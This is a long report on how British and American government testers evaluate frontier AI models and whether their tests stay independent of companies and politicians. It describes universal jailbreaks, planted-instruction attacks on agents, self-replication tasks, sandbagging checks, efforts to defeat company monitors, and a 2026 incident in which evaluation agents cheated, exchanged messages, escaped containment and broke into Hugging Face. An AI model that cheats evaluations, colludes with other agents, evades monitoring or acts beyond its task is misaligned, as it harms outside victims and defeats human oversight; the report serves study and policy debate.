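For its 2025 report, AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the biologists in relative terms, which is a score of about 61 percent.

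The lead was larger on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The experts scored 44 percent in biology, and the best models did almost 90 percent better, which puts them at about 83 percent. By mid-2025 models had also begun to beat experts at giving advice based on photographs, such as pictures of bacteria in a dish. The ability to work from photographs may matter more for a novice than general knowledge does, because a novice in a laboratory often can't describe the problem in words.

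AISI measured uplift directly in one study, in which people without scientific training wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with a leading model and some with only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan (95 percent interval, 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a 54 percent success rate in the model group, less than three times as high. The Scale Labs study of biology novices also found a roughly fourfold increase, but in accuracy rather than odds.

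AISI had laboratories carry out some of the plans that models wrote, to check that its scoring of the plans matched reality. It also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more did better. AISI gave no success rates for these laboratory studies. The link between consulting the model more and doing better is also weak evidence that the model helped, since the keenest participants may both ask more questions and work more carefully.

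The models of 2025 also had limits. They could find the DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, even from vague instructions. But they struggled to design a whole plasmid, making mistakes such as joining the sequences in the wrong order. AISI did not always give the models the best possible tools, so a determined user might have got further. Newer models may also have overcome the problem.

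AISI's biology results are harder to rely on than its hacking results because outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge the grading. The questions are private, and language models grade many of the answers. Outsiders can only run similar studies, as Scale Labs did.

### Safeguards and control

AISI also attacks the safeguards that companies put on their models. Its specialists look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. They found one in every system they had tested by late 2025. Finding one took 10 minutes with an already public method for one system, and more than 7 hours with a new method for another system released six months later.

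A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, cited the comparison as evidence of "huge strides". But the comparison covers only two systems and one subject, biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily. AISI found other subjects much easier to attack, and some recent systems could be broken with basic methods that anyone could look up. More capable models were hardly any better protected. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attack, so resistance depended mainly on how hard a company had worked on its defenses.

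Models that anyone can download are even harder to protect, because users can retrain them. In October 2026 AISI published a test of one possible remedy, removing dangerous material from the training data. This worked on models that work with proteins and did little damage to their useful abilities, but a determined user might be able to undo it with further training.

AISI also tests for abilities that might help a model escape human control. It uses simplified versions of the steps a model would have to complete to copy itself across the internet, such as renting computers or passing a bank's identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the success rate rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent for two models in summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining money and computers and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. In a real attempt, a model would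 have to complete all these steps in sequence without anyone noticing.

A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no models that reasoned about doing this, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. A good result may therefore show only how a model acts when it thinks it is being tested. Zero Energy doesn't have this problem, because a model can't fake a break-in.

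### The letter to the prime minister

On November 29, 2026, AISI sent the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, which the government published the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs. Liam Byrne, a committee member, posted a transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

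The letter concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. AISI told Burnham that companies were already using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development, though how far the trend would go was "highly uncertain". AISI also believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

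The newspaper also attributed to AISI the view that self-improvement without humans "has come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript, those words are Burnham's own comment on the passage he had just read out, and AISI's wording was more cautious.

The letter is a judgment by specialists who have tested the models, so nobody can repeat it like an experiment. The passages Burnham read give no probability or date, so it will also be hard to tell later whether AISI was right. The letter's warning about safety techniques is easier to support, because AISI had broken the safeguards of every system in its 2025 report, and in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) it reported that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening.

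### American tests of Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and the gap was widest in software and hacking. CAISI also planted instructions meant to divert agents from their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

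These figures are useful to a company that wants to build a customer service agent on a free model, but less useful for judging what a determined attacker could do. Anyone can download a DeepSeek model and cheaply train it to stop refusing, so its refusals would offer little protection even if they were as good as those of American models. The comparison of abilities might also change with more effort, because testers who know American models well may unintentionally give them better instructions and tools.

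CAISI has continued to test Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in June and August. According to NIST, anyone can download the weights of all three models. Outsiders can therefore run the same versions and repeat any part of the evaluations for which the questions are public.

The obvious complaint is that these tests mix measurement with industrial rivalry. CAISI's mandate includes American dominance of international standards. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan told the Commerce Department to check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and CAISI then found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading party narratives four times as often as American models did. It did not run a matching test for narratives the American government favors. The 2025 report also found that one American model did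 similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best, which helps buyers but has little to do with safety. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American superiority.

The center can measure accurately even though it has a mandate to promote American companies. Chinese models are popular, and their users need to know whether a stranger can hijack the models. DeepSeek or any university can rerun the tests and publish a correction. Britain's AISI, which has no such mandate, also found that downloadable models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed leading closed ones. In its internal hacking tests in 2025, downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though AISI warned that this did not show how soon they would match Mythos Preview.

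The defense is stronger for the scores than for the choice of tests. If CAISI picks questions it expects Chinese models to do badly on, the overall results can mislead even when every score is correct. CAISI could answer most of the complaint by publishing results from the same tests, including the political ones, for both American and Chinese models, and by letting its scientists announce them.

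### Flaws that companies fixed

The clearest effect of government testing is on the security of particular products. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. By combining them with planted instructions, an attacker could take over that computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

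That year, British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports about its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to changes. Anthropic also gave both institutes access to its safeguards, and reported that one attack they found led it to redesign part of its defenses rather than just block that attack.

Most of the evidence for these repairs comes from the companies, which like to appear cooperative, but the accounts are probably true because the companies had little reason to invent embarrassing flaws in their own products. When the 2025 report came out, a British minister claimed that testers and developers find and fix weaknesses before systems come into wide use, which the accounts don't fully support. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found the two weaknesses in the version that customers were already using.

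Other improvements may have nothing to do with governments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training methods and built on earlier improvements from its own automated attacks. Government testers may also have contributed, but it isn't possible to tell from these figures.

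### Releases that companies held back

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organizations, which could use it to find weaknesses in their own software. This is the best-known case of a company holding back a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic made the decision itself, before AISI published its test results. AISI's confirmation was still useful because AISI wasn't selling the model, and calling a product too dangerous to release is also good advertising. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the public evidence in June, also found a real jump in the ability to exploit weaknesses, but it was less sure that the model was better at finding them in practice.

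In other cases the tests had no visible effect on the release. OpenAI released o1 almost two weeks before the joint results appeared in December 2024, and both Astra models were already on the market when AISI announced that they had solved Zero Energy. Companies may sometimes postpone a release after a private warning from a government tester, but they would have good commercial reasons not to disclose it, so these delays would be impossible to count.

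### Policies that governments changed

After AISI's results on Mythos Preview, two British ministers wrote an open letter to businesses, urging boards to treat cybersecurity as their own responsibility. The letter largely repeated earlier calls. After Zero Energy, the NCSC urged organizations to reconsider their risk assessments. The tests clearly prompted the advice in both cases, but it is less clear whether anyone followed it.

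Burnham made larger announcements alongside AISI's letter to him. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he set up a Cabinet committee on AI that he chairs and called for an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He asked companies to be open about risks and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will also publish details of proposed international standards.

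Burnham told the MPs that his intervention had come from AISI and from talks with other leaders and the AI companies, some of which were asking for guardrails. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and Byrne's committee had recommended similar principles two weeks before the letter. In the same month, attackers who had probably used AI forced services at the pensions ministry offline. The letter reached Burnham a day before he spoke, so officials must have prepared much of the policy without it. They may, however, have heard the same advice from AISI in private.

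The new money can't be a result of the letter either, since the government had already announced the £120 million for AISI in October. AISI's earlier tests may have helped it win that increase, but the Treasury has many other reasons to spend money on AI.

Influence abroad is harder to trace. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) called the institute's work a blueprint for other governments and noted that American plans for vetting models had some similarities to it. The White House finalized a voluntary testing framework three months later, but American officials had run their own testing center since 2023 and could have reached the same idea independently. CAISI's 2025 assessment also cannot explain the first American restrictions on DeepSeek, because several agencies had banned it from official devices months earlier.

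The best-documented policy change was at AISI. In August 2026, it reported that agents in a hacking test had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests and, by October 1, had tightened control of internet access, begun to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. AISI then resumed most of its testing.

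## Can the tests be trusted when companies grant access and politicians control the budget?

Government testers can inform the public about an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access and the politicians who fund them let them work and publish. Either the developer or the politicians can distort what the public learns, even if the testers are careful and honest.

### What the testing agreements provide

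The first American agreements date from August 29, 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research ways to measure and reduce risks together, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company that stopped sending models would break its agreement without breaking the law.

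On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that developers often supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

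Outsiders know too little about the testing agreements to judge the tests. In 2024 NIST did not state how long before a release the testers would get a model, how many days they would have with it, whether the company could veto a report, or how either side could end the arrangement. The accounts of the 2026 agreements omit the same details. The agreements presumably include strict secrecy terms, since the companies are handing over unreleased products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers typically give outsiders this kind of access under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees.

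NIST also describes the American center as the industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing and joint research. That role is in tension with evaluating models, because staff who will need a company's cooperation on its next model have a reason to be tactful about the current one.

AISI works on similar terms in Britain and has no power to demand a model. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced agreements with both the American and British bodies to test its most advanced models and their safeguards. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Google and xAI would also give models to both.

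The two countries differ most clearly in what their testers publish. AISI named OpenAI's models in its results on Zero Energy and disclosed that agents misbehaved in its own hacking test. But its 2025 trends report didn't name the models, so readers can't use it to compare companies.

### What a restricted test can show

Brundage and colleagues also found that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. A short deadline matters most when the testers find nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specialist needs an average of 40 hours to find a certain flaw in a model's safeguards, and has the same chance of finding it in every hour. Then

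chance of missing the flaw = e^(−hours of testing ÷ 40)

A specialist with 20 hours would miss the flaw 61 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for one with 120 hours. Testers usually get better as they learn how a model behaves, so a short deadline probably does more harm than these figures show. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), some developers have reportedly demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times.

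Limited access has a similar effect. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the nonprofit evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An investigation like this can establish that certain things happened, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing else did.

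Limits on time and access weaken reassuring results more than alarming ones, so readers need to know what the testers didn't have time or permission to try.

A company that controls publication can also hide alarming results. Suppose a government tests 100 models and finds serious flaws in 20. If companies allow only the clean results to be published, readers see 80 good reports. Anyone with a list of the 100 models could still work out which ones had flaws.

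But suppose the government publishes only 8 of the 80 clean results, for lack of time or interest. Of the 92 models without a report, 20 have flaws. That is 22 percent, close to the 20 percent among all the models, so readers learn almost nothing from a missing report. The American center is closer to this second case. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST's list of its publications includes reports on only a few models.

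### The American center in 2026

In April 2026 the government hired a director for CAISI and fired that person within days, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. By early May the center had a new director, Chris Fall, who spoke for it when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall resigned after a few months. The center has had no permanent director since, and the head of NIST is also its acting director.

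The White House was also becoming more involved in running the center. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. The news site The Information reported this on October 12, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The Information also reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move.

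On November 8, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that the government had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. The sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. This could be the arrangement The Information described or a looser version of it. An informal reporting line is hard for Congress to oversee because there may be no written order on who can direct the testers.

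### Which reports stopped?

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Reports that officials had told it to stop date back to June. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the center had suddenly stopped releasing reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing.

The center still published some assessments. NIST released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on July 17, and that summer CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic.

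The center then helped write NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which came out in October. On November 24, sixteen days after the Associated Press story, NIST published the center's draft on measuring uplift. NIST issued its early November report on a workshop about AI incidents through its cybersecurity program, so that report is not evidence either way.

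The center's work on Chinese models doesn't seem to have slowed much. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out 31 days after the model's release, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out after 34 days. But every assessment of a particular model that NIST lists for 2026 is of a Chinese model. The last full assessment of an American model on the list is the December 2024 joint report on OpenAI's o1. AISI lists a similar joint report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from shortly before that.

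The center still publishes some reports, but it has mostly stopped publishing the ones that matter most for independence, those on models that American companies hand over voluntarily. The White House may have ordered this, or the companies may have insisted on it when they renegotiated their agreements. The 2024 reports show that publication was possible under the original memoranda, at least when the company didn't object. The results might also be too sensitive to release, although AISI has published results on leading American models. Without the terms of the new agreements, outsiders can't tell whether the companies or the politicians are responsible.

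### Closer to the president

Some critics of the new reporting line fear that the White House will politicize decisions on issues from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the center's findings in deference to the technology industry. In September, President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, ABC News reported. A test showing that a company had policed itself badly would embarrass both the company and the White House. Interference would be hard to detect, because the public would see only a milder report or none at all.

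Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible, since the center has a small budget and few other ways to get a president's attention. Testers who find something alarming also need to reach people who can act on it quickly, and a report that goes through several layers of the Commerce Department may arrive after the model's release. OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that the company finds the tests useful but isn't evidence that the center is independent.

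The British government published AISI's letter to Andy Burnham, which suggests that closeness to a head of government does not always silence testers. However, the letter supported policies Burnham was about to announce, so it is weak evidence of how a British government would treat a finding that undermined its plans. Testers would be safer if politicians had no say over publication, but both institutes are part of government departments.

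### Putting the center into law

The House bill would make it harder for a commerce secretary to redirect the American center, but the center would still depend on Congress for money each year and on companies for access and for consent to publish their information. Appropriating several years' money at once would protect the center from annual budget disputes.

Congress could require the center to list every model it tests within 90 days of the model's release, and to state whether the company or the government had withheld the results. The list would cost very little to publish, and the details of a weapons test could stay secret. If results were missing, readers would know who had withheld them, and journalists would know whom to ask. But some companies might stop volunteering their models, so the center might learn less even as the public learned more.

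### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside a company, usually in its offices, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues recommend this mainly for risks from AI that companies use internally. An evaluator who only sends questions to a model can't tell whether the company's monitoring would catch a misbehaving agent, or whether anyone reads the alerts.

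METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One member of its staff spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. That is a good result for three weeks of one person's work, though the assessment covered only a small part of what the company does. METR and Redwood carried out the second over six days at OpenAI.

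Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support.

Charnock and colleagues want these assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The company would see each report first and could remove sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavorable. The evaluators would tell readers whether the removals affected the conclusions. If the company denied them access to something, it would have to explain why. Serious concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body and, if that failed, to the government.

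Evaluators embedded in a company depend less on the information it chooses to send out, and private evaluators don't rely on politicians for access. But embedded evaluators depend even more on the company's permission to be there. Charnock and colleagues point to on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where inspectors have a legal right to enter. An AI company, however, can ask embedded evaluators to leave. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to see things as the staff do, and some may hope for a job there.

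Kalkar and colleagues cite a report that tensions have already arisen over publishing findings, and they worry that embedding evaluators in companies could make it normal for companies to set the terms of their own evaluation. A public grant could at least pay embedded evaluators' salaries, so that they depended on the company only for access.

### Someone else to choose and pay the evaluator

Companies currently choose the private evaluators who assess them. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposed a federal body to accredit auditors, assign them to companies and fund their work with fees from companies that opt in. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the paper, also spoke to the Associated Press about the American center and called for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

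An invented example shows why the assignment matters. Suppose five accredited auditors would report a certain serious flaw with probabilities of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent. A company that wants a clean report will hire the first, so the chance of the flaw being reported is 50 percent. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, that chance rises to 70 percent. Auditors also no longer gain business by being lenient, so the first might become stricter over time. Accreditation could also help by excluding the weakest auditors.

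Under this proposal, an auditor would not depend on any one company for its next job. But companies could still stay out, and those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to. If a few large developers paid most of the fees, they could also pressure the clearinghouse by threatening to leave.

The proposal also leaves politicians with some control. The Federation of American Scientists argues that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of an independent commission. The federation therefore wants private auditors to do the testing and a government clearinghouse to oversee them. The White House would have less direct control over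 each test, but a president who controlled the clearinghouse could still influence which auditors it accredited. Brundage and colleagues instead propose that a nonprofit oversee auditors, with the government approving its standards. That would make direct political control harder, though not impossible.

### Licensed verification organizations

An independent verification organization is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. In September 2026, California became the first state to pass a framework for these organizations. Kalkar and colleagues explain that an organization can earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but that no developer has to hire one. Connecticut had already approved a pilot with up to five such organizations.

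A license helps buyers and insurers recognize a competent evaluator, and an evaluator could lose its license for taking money improperly, but licensing doesn't by itself change who pays. Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the payer from the evaluator, and they want each finding to apply only to the version and use that the evaluator checked. Otherwise a company could show customers a good report on last year's model. Some of Kalkar's group work for organizations that evaluate AI, as do some of Brundage and colleagues, so both groups stand to gain from a larger market for evaluation. Separating the payer from the evaluator is still sensible, and it would end the arrangements that some evaluators find most comfortable.

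A federal draft from June 2026 would have CAISI license most of these organizations, and a bill introduced in July would give the job to the Commerce Department. The White House could then influence private testing through CAISI, whose independence is already in doubt. State licenses would spread that risk, since a president has no direct control over a state agency, but evaluators might have to follow several sets of rules.

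Even a licensed evaluator with no financial ties to a company must trust some of what the company tells it. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and consider the first the peak of current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet technically feasible. Governments could usefully fund research on reaching those levels, because developers have little reason to pay for better ways to detect their own deception.

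Companies can still refuse under all of these voluntary arrangements. From 2028, an Illinois law will require the largest developers to hire a third party each year for an independent audit. But unless the state controls the choice of auditor, a developer could hire the most lenient firm that qualifies.

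## Is funding without binding rules enough?

Developers in Britain and the United States can usually refuse a government test, or release a model that has done badly on one. How much this matters depends on what developers do when a test result could cost them money. Three events in 2026 provide some evidence: a break-in by AI agents during an evaluation, a voluntary pact between the White House and six companies, and the European Union's first use of its powers over advanced models.

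### Four positions

Some people think governments should learn to measure AI before they regulate it, because a legislature that can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one will require the wrong things. Whittlestone and Clark came close to this view in 2021, when they warned that governments without measurements of their own would legislate in a hurry after a surprising deployment. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Clark make the related argument that legislatures and regulators struggle to turn ordinary legal requirements into technical ones, which is why almost all government efforts to regulate AI have relied on outside standards bodies. Recent test results support them. A law based on AISI's December 2025 finding that models did badly on long simulated attacks would have been out of date by April 2026.

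President Trump thinks AI companies can police themselves and that limits would endanger America's lead. On September 29, he said he would "never stifle the growth of a technology" that he described as bigger than the industrial revolution, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He also described a race with China that has no second place. A better argument for his position is that companies know their own systems best, can change a safeguard within days, and suffer from their own accidents. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that innovation and safety don't conflict. If Huang is right, companies need little forcing to act safely.

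*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues for enforcement. Whittlestone was one of the lead authors, and others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and that a model's abilities can spread quickly. It describes self-regulation as an important first step that is unlikely to give enough protection. It proposes that risk assessments determine whether and how a company releases a model, possibly with an authority that can punish violations or refuse a license.

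*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can see what an organization does, they can make it explain itself, and they can impose consequences. Publicly funded tests help meet the first condition, and a parliamentary committee can help meet the second. Without a binding rule, no public body can penalize a developer simply for ignoring a bad test result.

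Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute in Washington, thinks the government is already doing too much. He called the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which the White House finalized in August, a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, but that the government won't publish the framework or say which models it covers. If customers come to expect government review, small companies will have to seek it even though no law requires them to. They will also be trying to satisfy rules they can't read, which large companies discussed with officials at the White House.

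### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running hacking evaluations on several models, including one it didn't intend to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

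Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

OpenAI had early warnings. One of its teams noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and using the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July didn't understand how significant this was. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20. OpenAI already used software that monitors models' reasoning, but not on these evaluations. It later concluded that the current version of this software would have alerted the security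 team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

This is strong evidence that a leading developer can have a useful safeguard and fail to apply it where it is needed, which supports Anderljung and colleagues' doubts about self-regulation. It is weaker evidence for a rule about releasing models. The model that did most of the damage was for internal use only, so a law requiring a test before release wouldn't have covered it. To prevent a similar incident, a law would have to apply to models that companies are still training, testing or using themselves. It would also need to address containment, because the danger came from the evaluation, and requiring more hacking tests alone could lead to more break-ins.

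Government testers have had similar trouble. Nolan reports that during AISI's hacking tests in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Before that summer, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Carelessness at one company can't explain all of these incidents. Testers need better ways to contain agents, and governments can fund that research with or without new laws.

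### The September pact

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to control and monitor their models, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

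At first it had no deadlines either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of the year. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" for a board committee meeting by then. No date was set for the auditors to finish.

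The companies signed ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so public alarm can evidently produce promises quickly. But some companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. None of the deadlines had passed by December 6, so the pact is not yet evidence that companies keep such promises. Even if all six hire auditors on time, they will face a harder test if an auditor finds a serious fault just before a profitable release.

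Two people who sell audits want stricter rules for auditors. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that provides accredited AI assurance services, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Established firms could gain from rules that keep new competitors out, which is the type of harm Thierer's side worries about. But the complaint is sound, because the companies can meet their December deadline with a cheap audit as easily as with a thorough one.

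### When cooperation is expensive

Suppose, with invented figures, that a test finds a fault that would take a month to fix, and that the delay would cost the developer $400 million. A company that cares only about money will wait if

cost of delay < expected cost of an accident to the company + chance of a fine × size of the fine

If the company expects accidents, lawsuits and bad publicity to cost it $150 million, it will release the model. Suppose a law adds a 20 percent chance of a fine of 3 percent of its $50 billion turnover. The expected fine is $300 million, which raises the expected cost of release to $450 million, so the company waits. If the delay cost $500 million, it would release the model despite the law. A power to keep the model off the market, which the European Commission also has, would be more effective than the fine.

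Harm to other people counts in this calculation only if the company expects to pay for it. This is the main economic argument for binding rules, and it holds even if no one at the company is malicious.

In 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the break-in and reported "significant cost and delays to frontier research". On September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Trump's supporters can fairly cite both decisions as examples of self-policing. The decisions also weaken the claim that avoiding rules always speeds up innovation, since an accident can delay research too.

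However, OpenAI made these decisions after a public disaster, so they don't show how a company would treat a private warning. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. That is closer to the situation of a government tester that privately reports a fault.

Competition discourages companies from delaying a release, because a company that delays alone may lose customers to its rivals. It would lose much less if they all delayed. A developer could therefore want more caution and still release early. A binding rule would assure each company that its rivals had to wait too. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center wants regulation and legal liability, and also wants to change the race between developers, which he thinks leads them to make unsafe decisions.

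The August framework could provide better evidence about cooperation. During the review, the company's employees would reportedly have limited access to the model, so a company that submitted its best model for the full 30 days would give up some of the model's help with research. If companies kept doing that, the case for voluntary testing would be much stronger. But outsiders may never find out whether they do, because the government is keeping the framework private.

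Investigations can also depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove any information that wasn't already public. METR wrote that it knew its work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its drafting and editing. It stands by its conclusions and praised OpenAI for sharing more data when asked. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence, like the NTSB after a plane crash, wouldn't have to worry about losing access to future investigations.

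### Publicity, purchasing and hidden regulation

Publicity did change what OpenAI disclosed. Three days after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported the pressure on the company, and OpenAI said it would publish a technical report, which it did a month later. But Hugging Face, an outside victim, had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI could hardly keep it quiet. Publicity can do much less about a fault that only the developer and a government tester know about.

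Lawsuits probably also influenced the companies. OpenAI faces a class action over the break-in, and Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" from the use of its products. No federal law required a test before release, but laws on hacking and damage still applied. The companies' behavior in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what they would do without any legal pressure.

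There is less evidence about purchasing. It is too early to know whether the American center's tests for federal buyers will affect sales.

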